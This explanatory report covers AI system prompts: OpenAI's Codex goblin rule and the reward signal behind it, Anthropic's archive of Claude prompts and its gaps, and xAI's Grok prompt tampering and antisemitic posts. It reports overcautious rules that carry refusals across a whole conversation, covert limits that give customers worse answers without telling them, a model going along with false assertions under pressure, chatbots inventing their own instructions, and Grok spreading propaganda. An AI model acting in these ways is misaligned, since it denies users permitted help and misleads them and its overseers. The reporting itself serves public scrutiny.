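OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, on GitHub. Shortly after the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, readers found that the new model's instructions banned mention of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request clearly called for it. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report, notes that the ban appeared twice and that the instructions for earlier models in the same file contained no similar ban.

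A reader could guess from that comparison that OpenAI was suppressing a habit in the new model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive* mentions user complaints about the habit, with goblins turning up in unrelated conversations. The file gave no indication of what caused it.

OpenAI published its explanation, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, launched the previous November, was overfamiliar, and staff checked for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

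OpenAI's system prompt for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, but the parts the company quoted did not mention goblins. It traced the cause to a reward signal it had used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

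OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of creatures such as goblins increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. The company thinks the problem then grew through a feedback loop in which the model wrote answers containing goblins, some of those answers became examples for later training, and the next model learned the habit from them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in its training examples.

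OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added the line to Codex as a stopgap. The explanation is persuasive because several kinds of evidence support it, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI didn't report training the same model without the reward, and a different cause could have increased the creature words in both sets of answers. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

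The model's mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, but the way they spread is relevant to more serious complaints, because a reward meant for one optional personality seems to have changed how the model talked to people who had never chosen it. OpenAI didn't say whether it had checked its other personalities for the same effect. It also didn't return to the complaint that started the investigation, that the model was too familiar with users, which is much harder to measure than mentions of goblins.

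### Starting from the output or from the text

Claude's users first had to show that something had changed. Laurenzo needed thousands of saved sessions to do this, and she still had to argue with Cherny about what they meant. Readers of the Codex file only had to compare two entries, and OpenAI could hardly dispute what they found because it had written the line itself.

A public, dated prompt for Claude Code would have helped users identify one of the six causes in Anthropic's two reports. On 16 April they could have seen the new length limits, suspected them at once, and tested Claude with and without them. The prompt would not have helped with the other five causes, which were three server bugs, a setting, and a fault in how the program handled old reasoning. Users depended on Anthropic to investigate those and report what it found.

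OpenAI's readers also depended on the company to explain the cause, but they could apply a remedy themselves. OpenAI ended its post with a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so anyone who disagreed with the rule could switch it off and see what GPT-5.5 did.

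## Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude, 2024 to 2026

Since August 2024, Anthropic has published system prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps. It dates each version and keeps the old ones, so anyone can see that a rule changed without waiting for a leak or a postmortem. Readers usually have to guess why it changed, and the published text is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic doesn't publish its instructions for Claude Code, so its users had no file like the one where readers found OpenAI's goblin rule.

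### From three prompts to an archive

Anthropic first published the prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. VentureBeat quoted Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, promising to "log changes we make to the default system prompts" for the website and apps. Some of the rules were plainly meant to fix problems with Claude's behavior. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, highlighted an instruction never to begin a response with "Certainly", and another to behave as if "completely face blind", so that Claude would not identify people in photographs.

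A copy of Anthropic's index from August 2026 listed 29 dated prompts for 17 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone had four between July and November 2024. The prompts have also become longer. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page that contains the English prompt of 9 June, has about 22,000 characters. Anthropic's German page for the next model, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has about 28,000. The November prompt for Fable 5.2 has 31,881, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

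The index is an imperfect record. The August copy has no entry for Claude Sonnet 5, although Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists Sonnet 5 among the available models. Anthropic also wrote in the index that recent models have one entry each because each model ID refers to a fixed snapshot, but by November Opus 5 had three dated prompts and Anthropic had revised the one for Opus 4.7, a model from April. So a user who notices that an older Claude model behaves differently should check the archive before concluding that Anthropic retrained it.

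### How outsiders compare the versions

Few people will read two prompts this long side by side. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes a quicker way to compare them. Willison had software copy each published prompt into a file and record the files in Git, a program developers use to track versions of their code. Each version carried the date Anthropic published it. Git could then show which words Anthropic had added or removed between any two dates.

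By September 2026 this had become a public collection that checks Anthropic's pages once a day. One file per model family shows how the prompt changed from one model to the next, and one file per model version shows edits Anthropic made without releasing a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna briefly summarizes every change. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) says he chose Luna mainly because Claude's own prompt might influence how Claude summarized it.

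In 2025 Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually suggest that somebody has already done the stupid thing. That is often a good guess about why a rule was added, but the reason for deleting one is harder to infer. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It removed the line for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The line returned for Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, so even if Willison was right about Opus 4.7, the habit had evidently come back. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) traced the line across the generations and called it a "hot fix", a quick repair for something that training hadn't removed.

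### Opus 4.7 and its rules on child safety, eating and one-word answers

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and Willison published a diff of its prompt two days later. The child-safety section had grown a great deal. Under one new rule, after Claude refuses a request on child-safety grounds, it must treat everything else the user asks in that conversation with "extreme caution". If Claude mistakenly refuses a teacher's harmless question on these grounds, it could therefore be wary of the teacher's unrelated questions afterwards. Someone who has read the rule knows to start a new conversation, and can also object that the rule lets one mistaken refusal affect the rest of a conversation.

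Under the rule on eating, Claude should give no specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for food or exercise once a user shows signs of disordered eating. In earlier prompts, Anthropic had told Claude not to encourage unhealthy eating but hadn't banned these details. This time it explained that they could trigger disordered behavior even when meant to help. It didn't define the signs of disordered eating, so if a recovering user wants help following a dietitian's meal plan, Claude might withhold the numbers the dietitian prescribed. Some programmers complained online that rules like this overprotect every user.

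Anthropic also wrote that Claude may decline to give a yes-or-no answer about a contested issue or person, and can explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate. Willison saw this as a defense against the popular trick of getting a chatbot to answer a loaded question in one word and posting the screenshot. Anthropic may well have added it for that reason, but the wording is equally consistent with wanting to avoid misleading the person who asked, as one-word answers to complicated questions often do.

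Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) still contained all three rules on 9 November, though Anthropic had shortened the one about one-word answers.

In the April prompt for the website, Anthropic also told Claude to keep its responses "focused and concise", and Willison could quote the line within two days. But users of Claude Code learned of the numerical length limits in that tool's prompt only from the postmortem.

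### The export-control notice in Opus 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to them on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that gives Claude these dates and tells it to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly".

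Anthropic explains in the notice that Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so without the notice the model might deny that they had happened. Willison (2026) read it the same way. That explanation is probably right but incomplete. Opus 4.7's knowledge ends even earlier, in January 2026, yet its November prompt has no such notice. Perhaps Anthropic expected fewer people to ask an older model.

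Anthropic also tells Claude not to share opinions about the export controls, a government action against Anthropic. This looks ordinary alongside the rest of the prompt, which tells Claude to be cautious about giving opinions on any contested political topic. Readers have more reason to object that Claude refers people who want to know more to Anthropic's own statement, since Anthropic was a party to the dispute and the notice doesn't explain why the government imposed the controls. The notice does tell Claude to search for newer information when it can.

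Another passage in the same prompt is easier to fault. When Fable 5 receives a request on certain risky topics, Anthropic's software passes it to a different model. To help Claude explain this, the prompt includes what it calls a quote from Anthropic's blog post. The quote names the other model as Claude Opus 5, but a copy of the post from the time of the suspension has "Claude Opus 4.8". Anthropic may have updated the post later. If it didn't, it has told Claude to attribute to Anthropic a sentence that Anthropic never published. Anyone with both texts can ask Anthropic to explain the difference.

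### Fable 5.1 and the ban on song lyrics

The Fable 5.1 prompt, dated 1 September 2026, adds a long rule against reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books "in whole or in part". After refusing once, Claude must also refuse narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. The rule covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song, so a songwriter who works that way may have trouble getting help.

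Willison noticed that the rule appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. But the ban is older than the lawsuit. Claude 4's unpublished search instructions, which Willison had read in a leaked copy in May 2025, already prohibited Claude from reproducing lyrics "in ANY form". The policy had therefore existed for at least 15 months before it appeared in the published prompts.

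The lawsuit could still explain why Anthropic put the rule in the core prompt or made it so thorough. It explains the rest of the passage less well, because Anthropic also banned drawings of known characters, logos and album covers, which have nothing to do with lyrics. Willison suggested that Anthropic added that part because Claude may have become good enough at drawing with code for it to matter. Anthropic hasn't given a reason for either part, and an explanation that mentioned the lawsuit could easily be used as evidence in it.

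Because the exact wording is published, readers can make precise objections to some rules without guessing why Anthropic wrote them. One rule lets Claude reproduce songs and poems first published before 1929. In the United States, copyright in works published in 1929 and 1930 has also expired, so the rule excludes two years of material that anyone may legally copy. Anthropic might want a margin for error, or it could be using an old date.

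Willison also tested one rule. The prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude says it can't draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. This is good evidence that the published text was in use, but weak evidence of how Claude treats other characters, because the prompt already contained the answer to this request.

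### The missing rules on dependence

By September, Anthropic had also removed a paragraph that was in the June version of the Fable prompt. In it, Anthropic had written that Claude "does not want to foster over-reliance" on itself and that Claude should never thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or express a desire for them to continue.

In a December 2025 letter to Anthropic and others, state attorneys general had listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of these products. Breunig wanted to see the data behind the deletion. In the best case Breunig imagined, the rules had made Claude end conversations too abruptly; in the worst, they had led people to use Claude less.

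Nothing in the text favors either explanation, and there are others. Anthropic may have trained the behavior into the model and decided it no longer needed the paragraph, or it may have moved the paragraph to an unpublished part of the prompt. The paragraph is also absent from the November prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so the decision probably wasn't specific to Fable 5.1.

A diff also leaves out what stayed the same. Luna's summary correctly reported that Anthropic had dropped its rules against encouraging dependence, but Anthropic kept a separate rule that when users are ready to leave, Claude "doesn't ask them to stay". A critic could fairly say that no published rule now prevents Claude from encouraging users to keep talking before they have decided to stop, but not that Claude may now beg them to stay once they have.

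Outsiders could test the effect of the deletion, though not the motive for it. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API write their own system prompts, so they could run Fable 5.1 with the published September text, restore the deleted paragraph in half of the conversations, and compare how often Claude invites the user to continue. This ablation would only approximate Claude's behavior on the website, because developers wouldn't have the rest of the prompt used there.

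### What Anthropic leaves out

A diff of the published text can be misleading, as Anthropic's rules on abusive users show. In November 2025, Willison (2025) recorded a new line in the prompts for three models saying that Claude could "insist on kindness and dignity" when someone insulted it. By June 2026, the Fable 5 prompt also allowed Claude to close the chat with a tool called end_conversation after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool and says only that Claude shouldn't become "increasingly submissive" when a user is abusive.

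When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described rules for ending abusive conversations, although anyone who compared the two texts would have concluded that Claude no longer ends them. It said it would first try several times to redirect the conversation, then give a clear warning, and close the chat only if the abuse continued. It could also close a chat if the user asked and then confirmed. It said these rules came from blocks that Anthropic adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on.

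A chatbot can make up an account of its own instructions, as Gemini did in some explanations of its images. Claude's account is more credible because Anthropic had named the tool in the June prompt, and leaked copies of Claude's prompts contain blocks of the same kind. If the account is accurate, Anthropic moved the rule out of public view and also changed it, replacing a single warning with "several" attempts to redirect the user.

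| Text that Claude may receive | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|
| Core prompt for the website and mobile apps | Full text, with dates and earlier versions |
| Descriptions of tools, such as web search | Nothing in the archive |
| Rules for features such as memory, past chats and ending a conversation | Little or nothing |
| Reminders that Anthropic inserts during a chat | Six names, and the purpose of one |
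| Prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork (an app for office work) | Nothing in the archive |
| Prompts for products that other companies build through the API | Nothing, since those companies write their own |

Willison considers the tool descriptions arguably more important than the published text for people who want to get the most out of Claude. In April 2026 he listed 23 tools that Claude could use on its website. The descriptions also matter to critics, because a rule about when Claude searches the web or which sources it prefers can change an answer about a politician as much as any rule on political balance.

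Anthropic discloses that the reminders exist but doesn't publish their text. It may add one to a user's message when its software detects a certain kind of content. One called "ip_reminder" was already on the list in June, so Anthropic probably had some further instruction about intellectual property before the lyrics ban appeared. Anthropic also promises in the prompt that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, which users can quote but can't check.

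The gap is different for the API, because Anthropic doesn't write the system prompts used there. Anthropic reports in its system card for the 5.1 models that Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. At least in some circumstances, it more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Someone talking to another company's chatbot built on such a model can't read the prompt that matters most, because neither company has published it.

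### What the leaked prompts can show

Leaked copies give outsiders their best reason to believe that the published text is real. The leaked Claude 4 prompt that Willison read in 2025 began with the same material that Anthropic had posted, and the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig used includes passages from the official page. The Fable 5.1 prompt also contains passages that Anthropic hasn't published, such as detailed rules on which financial facts Claude may store in its memory. Claude may store the size of someone's rent payment, for example, but not their salary.

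Comparisons of length are much less reliable. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reports a leaked text of about 275,000 characters, with rules on memory, search and copyright and technical definitions for 46 tools. It doesn't identify which Claude product the text came from, so its length can't be compared with the 28,000 characters that Anthropic published for the website.

In November, the same outlet reported that a leaked Fable 5.2 prompt was 30 times longer than the official one. 凤凰网 counted 953,659 characters, but attributed the leaked text to Claude Code. Anthropic's official text is for the website and mobile apps, so the report compares two products, and Anthropic has never claimed to publish Claude Code's prompt in this archive. The attribution is also uncertain, because the article describes instructions for booking a restaurant by phone and renewing a prescription, which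 seem out of place in a programming tool.

The totals also mix different kinds of text. By the outlet's own count, about 758,000 of the characters are tool definitions and manuals for specific tasks, and about 196,000 are core behavior, memory and safety rules. A critic would care about many of these rules, but little about the technical format Claude uses to fill in a form.

The article also describes a leaked line saying that Anthropic had weakened the model's ability to optimize the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and that Claude should therefore doubt its own judgment on such tasks. The article concludes that Anthropic wants to stop others from using Claude to train their own AI, which goes further than the line it describes. A change in the official prompts might be related. In October, Anthropic told Opus 5 that the public Fable model had extra safety measures for "biology, cybersecurity,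 and LLM R&D" (the last meaning research on language models). On 9 November, the prompt began to refer to Fable 5.2 and no longer mentioned language-model research. Someone who read only the official prompts might think Anthropic had lifted that restriction. If the leaked line is authentic, Anthropic may instead have built a version of the restriction into the underlying model, where it would affect Mythos too.

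### Rules without reasons

Anthropic's staff have occasionally explained the prompts. Amanda Askell went through an early one in detail in March 2024, months before the archive existed. Some rules in the prompts include a short reason, such as the Fable 5.1 prompt's comment that formatting can feel too formal in an emotional conversation. But Anthropic seldom explains why it added or removed a rule when it did.

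The clearest exception is in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where Anthropic (2026) reported that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors and had room to improve on child safety. Anthropic said that updates to the website's prompt had largely dealt with these problems and that it was working to address them in training for future models. This supports the view that many safety rules are temporary fixes. A business using the same model through the API doesn't get the fix unless it writes its own. Anthropic didn't say which lines it had added, so readers still have to work out which parts of the prompt the explanation refers to.

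Two revisions of the Opus 5 prompt show how much guesswork remains. On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added rules on politicians and voting. One barred Claude from answering questions about how to vote by pointing users to the candidate or party associated with their ideology or another characteristic. On 9 November, six days after the election, Anthropic rewrote that rule. Claude may now name a candidate who fits the views a user has described, though it won't recommend a party or fill out a ballot.

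The first edit was presumably about the election. The second may have responded to complaints that Claude had been unhelpful to voters, but Anthropic also revised other prompts that day and gave no reason for the change. A voter who found Claude evasive on election day can see that the company later loosened the rule, but can't tell whether it agreed that the old one was wrong.

There is no known case of Anthropic changing a line in a published Claude prompt because someone objected to it. There is no obvious place to send such an objection. The documentation pages end with the question "Was this page helpful?", and the prompt tells Claude it can mention the thumbs-down button to unhappy users, but neither commits Anthropic to replying.

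Some changes follow complaints about Claude's behavior. Willison describes the overuse of words like "honestly" as a common complaint, and Anthropic brought back the rule against them. Breunig blamed Fable 5's poor writing partly on a rule that discouraged bulleted lists, saying the model packed the same short, curt points into paragraphs instead. Anthropic relaxed that rule in Fable 5.1 before Breunig published this criticism, and there is no sign that an earlier objection to the wording prompted the change.

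The best-documented reversal concerned covert limits on Fable 5's help with building advanced AI, a policy Anthropic had announced outside the prompts. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026), who found the justification "pretty science-fiction". Because Anthropic had stated both the rule and its reason, researchers could dispute whether slowing down AI research justified giving customers worse answers without telling them.

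## Grok's unauthorized prompt changes and xAI's decision to publish, February to May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, nine months after Anthropic first published Claude's. It did so under pressure. By xAI's own account, unapproved changes to the prompt had twice in three months altered what Grok told people about politics.

Grok's mistakes are easier to spot than most chatbots' because it often answers in public. Anyone on X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag @grok in a post and get a short reply that everyone else can read.

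### The line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Less than a week later, a user asked it who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was, and told it to print the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, Grok's list included rules the user hadn't supplied, one of which was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots of the line to Wyatt Walls, the name used by an X account that posts about AI and law. The incident is sometimes misdated to 2024, before Grok 3 existed.

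The screenshots alone would have proved little, because chatbots can invent instructions, but Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder in charge of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

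Babuschkin thought this showed that "the system is working as it should". In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts because users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". He had a point, since an ordinary user had found and quoted an objectionable rule and xAI had removed it within days. There is no known case of a Claude user getting a rule removed this way.

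Without anyone else's approval, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt that changed how it answered questions about the company's owner. People outside xAI caught the problem. Grok would reveal its prompt when asked, but xAI published no official copy, so nobody outside could look up when the employee had added the line or what else had changed.

Removing the line may not have restored Grok's earlier answers. When Nolan asked Grok similar questions, its answers still included the claim that Musk "amplifies disinformation". But according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before, and in tests that April they no longer listed the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. That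 is possible, but Grok's answers also vary between attempts and depend on what its searches find. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

### "White genocide" and xAI's three promises

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people asked. The phrase comes from a far-right conspiracy theory about organized killings of white South Africans, especially farmers. Czopek explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized such killings.

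404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok gave them, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, other users got similar replies when they asked about a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got the same kind of reply in its own test, so the screenshots users shared weren't simply fakes. When users complained that Grok was off topic, it apologized and went back to South Africa. X later appeared to delete the replies, so the screenshots became the main record of them.

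The subject made people suspicious of Musk, who is from South Africa and had promoted the claim himself. The first white South Africans to receive refugee status from President Trump were also arriving in the United States that week.

xAI responded on the evening of 15 May. It wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day, there had been "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of xAI's policies. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three things, which IT-Online quotes at length:

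- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, so the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make".
- It would add "checks and measures" to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Outsiders could easily see whether xAI had kept the first promise at all by checking whether the files had appeared. The second was much harder to check. xAI already had a code review process for prompts, in which a colleague examines a change before it goes live. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said this process "was circumvented in this incident", but it didn't say how. After February, the company had strong reason to make sure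 that nobody could edit the prompt alone, so critics could fairly ask why someone still could in May.

Members of Congress asked about this promise two months later, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two representatives quoted xAI's words and asked, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" They requested an answer by 11 August. A letter can't compel one, but the lawmakers could hold the company to a specific commitment instead of complaining about Grok in general.

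### What xAI did not disclose

In some ways, xAI revealed less in May than Babuschkin had in February.

| Question | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the added text say? | xAI confirmed the line users had found | Only that it concerned "a political topic" |
| Who added it? | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not disclosed |
| Why? | The employee thought it would help | Not disclosed |
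| When? | Not disclosed | About 3:15 a.m. on 14 May |
| How did it get past review? | The employee asked nobody | Someone got around the process, by an unstated method |
| Was Musk involved? | xAI said no | Not mentioned |

xAI also wrote that it had conducted "a thorough investigation" but published no findings from it. Gizmodo noticed that the company strongly hinted at an insider without plainly saying that an employee was responsible. The promise to control what employees can edit points the same way, but it doesn't identify anyone.

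Many people tried to fill these gaps by asking Grok. Some users received the reply that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to accept white genocide as real, which is quoted in the headline of *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed Grok to promote the idea, the reply was no. The two replies contradict each other, and neither is evidence of what the prompt contained. The text Grok gave in February became reliable only when Babuschkin confirmed it, and xAI never confirmed any of the versions that circulated in May.

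The missing text matters because xAI's short description doesn't explain why an instruction to give a certain response about South Africa affected answers to questions about baseball. The text may have told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, which would be deliberate propaganda on every topic. Or it may have been meant only for relevant questions and Grok applied it too widely, in which case it was a slanted rule that somebody wrote badly. In a 404 Media report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial said it was "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly, which fits a hasty edit with clumsy results.

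Some critics believed that Musk was behind the change. Futurism (2025) wrote that it wouldn't be surprising if he were giving the instructions himself. Their best argument is that one change protected Musk from criticism and the other promoted a claim he had been making, which would be quite a coincidence if two employees had made unrelated mistakes. But employees who wanted to please Musk could have made both changes without an order from him. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration, so any control he had over its opinions was far from complete. The public evidence gives good reason to suspect that xAI's culture or leadership influenced the changes, but it doesn't establish who made the May edit.

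### The published prompts and the Holocaust reply

xAI put the prompts on GitHub within about a day of its statement. Neowin (2025) called this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public, which is wrong, because Anthropic had done so first. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* correctly named both companies as rare exceptions among the major developers.

The files covered Grok's main chat assistant and the bot on X, among other features. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, describes the files as templates. Software fills in a template's gaps and applies its conditions for each conversation, so the text Grok receives differs slightly from even an accurate file.

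The instructions for the X bot attracted the most attention. xAI told it to be extremely skeptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to its core beliefs in truth-seeking and neutrality. The rule about deference singles out mainstream sources for suspicion, though being mainstream is a poor guide to how good a source's evidence is. It would apply to the New York Times and a peer-reviewed history but not to an anonymous X account. Readers could still take the rule as good sense, since newspapers and officials do make mistakes.

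On 15 May, Grok gave readers a reason to worry about such a rule when someone asked it how many Jews the Nazis had killed. In a reply that Futurism quotes, Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". Historians have extensive primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records.

The Decoder suggested that the unauthorized change might have caused the Holocaust reply too, citing Grok output shared by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. That output listed skepticism of "mainstream narratives" among Grok's temporary instructions, but it is again only Grok's description of its own prompt. The ordinary prompt is also a plausible cause, because it contained similar language about skepticism and xAI hadn't disowned it. xAI never clarified whether the reply was connected with the unauthorized change. It said when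 the change began but not when staff reversed it, so nobody outside the company can tell which prompt was in use when Grok generated the reply.

Grok gave users conflicting explanations of its Holocaust comment. It told one that the comment had been "nuanced, not skeptical", and another that a rogue employee's unauthorized change had caused it. In their July letter, Rosen and colleagues wrote that xAI had blamed the comment on an "unauthorized modification", but the company statement they cited was about the replies on South Africa. They appear to have attributed to xAI an explanation that only Grok had given.

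Because xAI had published the prompt and already offered Grok 3 through its API, a critic could have asked the model about the Holocaust with and without the line about mainstream authority. If doubts about the death toll had appeared only with the line in place, the fault would have been in a rule that xAI had approved, and the company could not have blamed an unauthorized edit. The Decoder ran a simpler check on 21 May and found that Grok relied on mainstream academic sources for the same subject. This is some evidence that the published rule was not the cause, though xAI could have changed something else in the meantime.

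### GitHub as a place to object

Willison had to build a version history of Anthropic's prompts himself, but GitHub automatically keeps one for xAI's. Each time xAI's staff save a new version of a file there, GitHub records a "commit" with a date, an author and a diff.

GitHub also gives outsiders two formal ways to object. They can open an "issue", a public thread about a problem where others can add evidence or disagree, or submit a "pull request" with exact new wording for xAI to accept or reject. For instance, someone who disliked the rule on skepticism could propose telling Grok to judge every source by its evidence, mainstream or not. The proposal would stay attached to the text it would change, making it much easier to find later than a complaint posted on X.

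By August 2026, the prompts had about 4,400 stars (similar to bookmarks) and 500 forks (copies that users make for themselves) on the company's GitHub page, which then used the name SpaceXAI. These figures show interest in the prompts, but not how many people raised an objection or whether anyone at the company read one.

xAI had promised only that the public could give feedback. It did not undertake to reply, to explain a rejection, or to wait for comments before using a new prompt. Accepting a pull request wouldn't by itself change Grok either, since the repository (the collection of files on GitHub) was separate from the system that ran the chatbot. Staff updated it by hand, and in July 2025 it turned out to lack a line that xAI said had been in use. There is no known case of an outsider's proposed edit becoming a lasting part of Grok's prompt.

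The complaints that did lead to changes mostly began on X. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. xAI acknowledged the problem, changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). It added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. GitHub was useful here mainly after the complaint had succeeded, because users could read the new instruction, test it, and object again if it failed.

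Later evidence suggests that readers could not count on seeing "every prompt change". *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated tests of how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025, its answers on the web scored from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later they all scored between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no change. Answers through the API averaged 24.8 both times, which suggests that something changed in the web product and not in the model developers were using. A prompt edit may well have been the cause, since Musk shared a post on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompts. But xAI was also quietly testing a new model, Grok 4.1, on some users in the first half of November, and that could have caused the same shift.

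By May 2026, according to SourcePulse, nobody had updated the repository for about six months. xAI had released two more versions of Grok that year, in February and April. It may have left the prompts unchanged through both releases or stopped publishing the changes, but the repository doesn't show which.

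## Grok's antisemitic posts and the prompt lines missing from the public record, July 2025

Seven weeks after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic abuse on X for much of a day. Readers of the published prompt quickly found a line that seemed to have caused the posts. Four days after the incident, xAI blamed other lines, which it had never published.

### From a prompt edit to an apology

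In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on 6 July, xAI added several lines to the published prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. The Verge quoted both instructions the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* and warned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

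The worst posts came on 8 July. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok accused an X user of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, then implied that the surname on the account, Steinberg, explained the behavior. Asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

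xAI stopped the bot's replies that afternoon and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt the same day. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI published its postmortem on 12 July.

### Two sets of lines

Most outsiders blamed the edit they could see. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council suggested that the "politically incorrect" line had caused the posts, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI's capabilities and dangers, linked the same edit to a wider rightward shift in Grok's answers. Willison's "best guess" was that the new lines had caused the posts.

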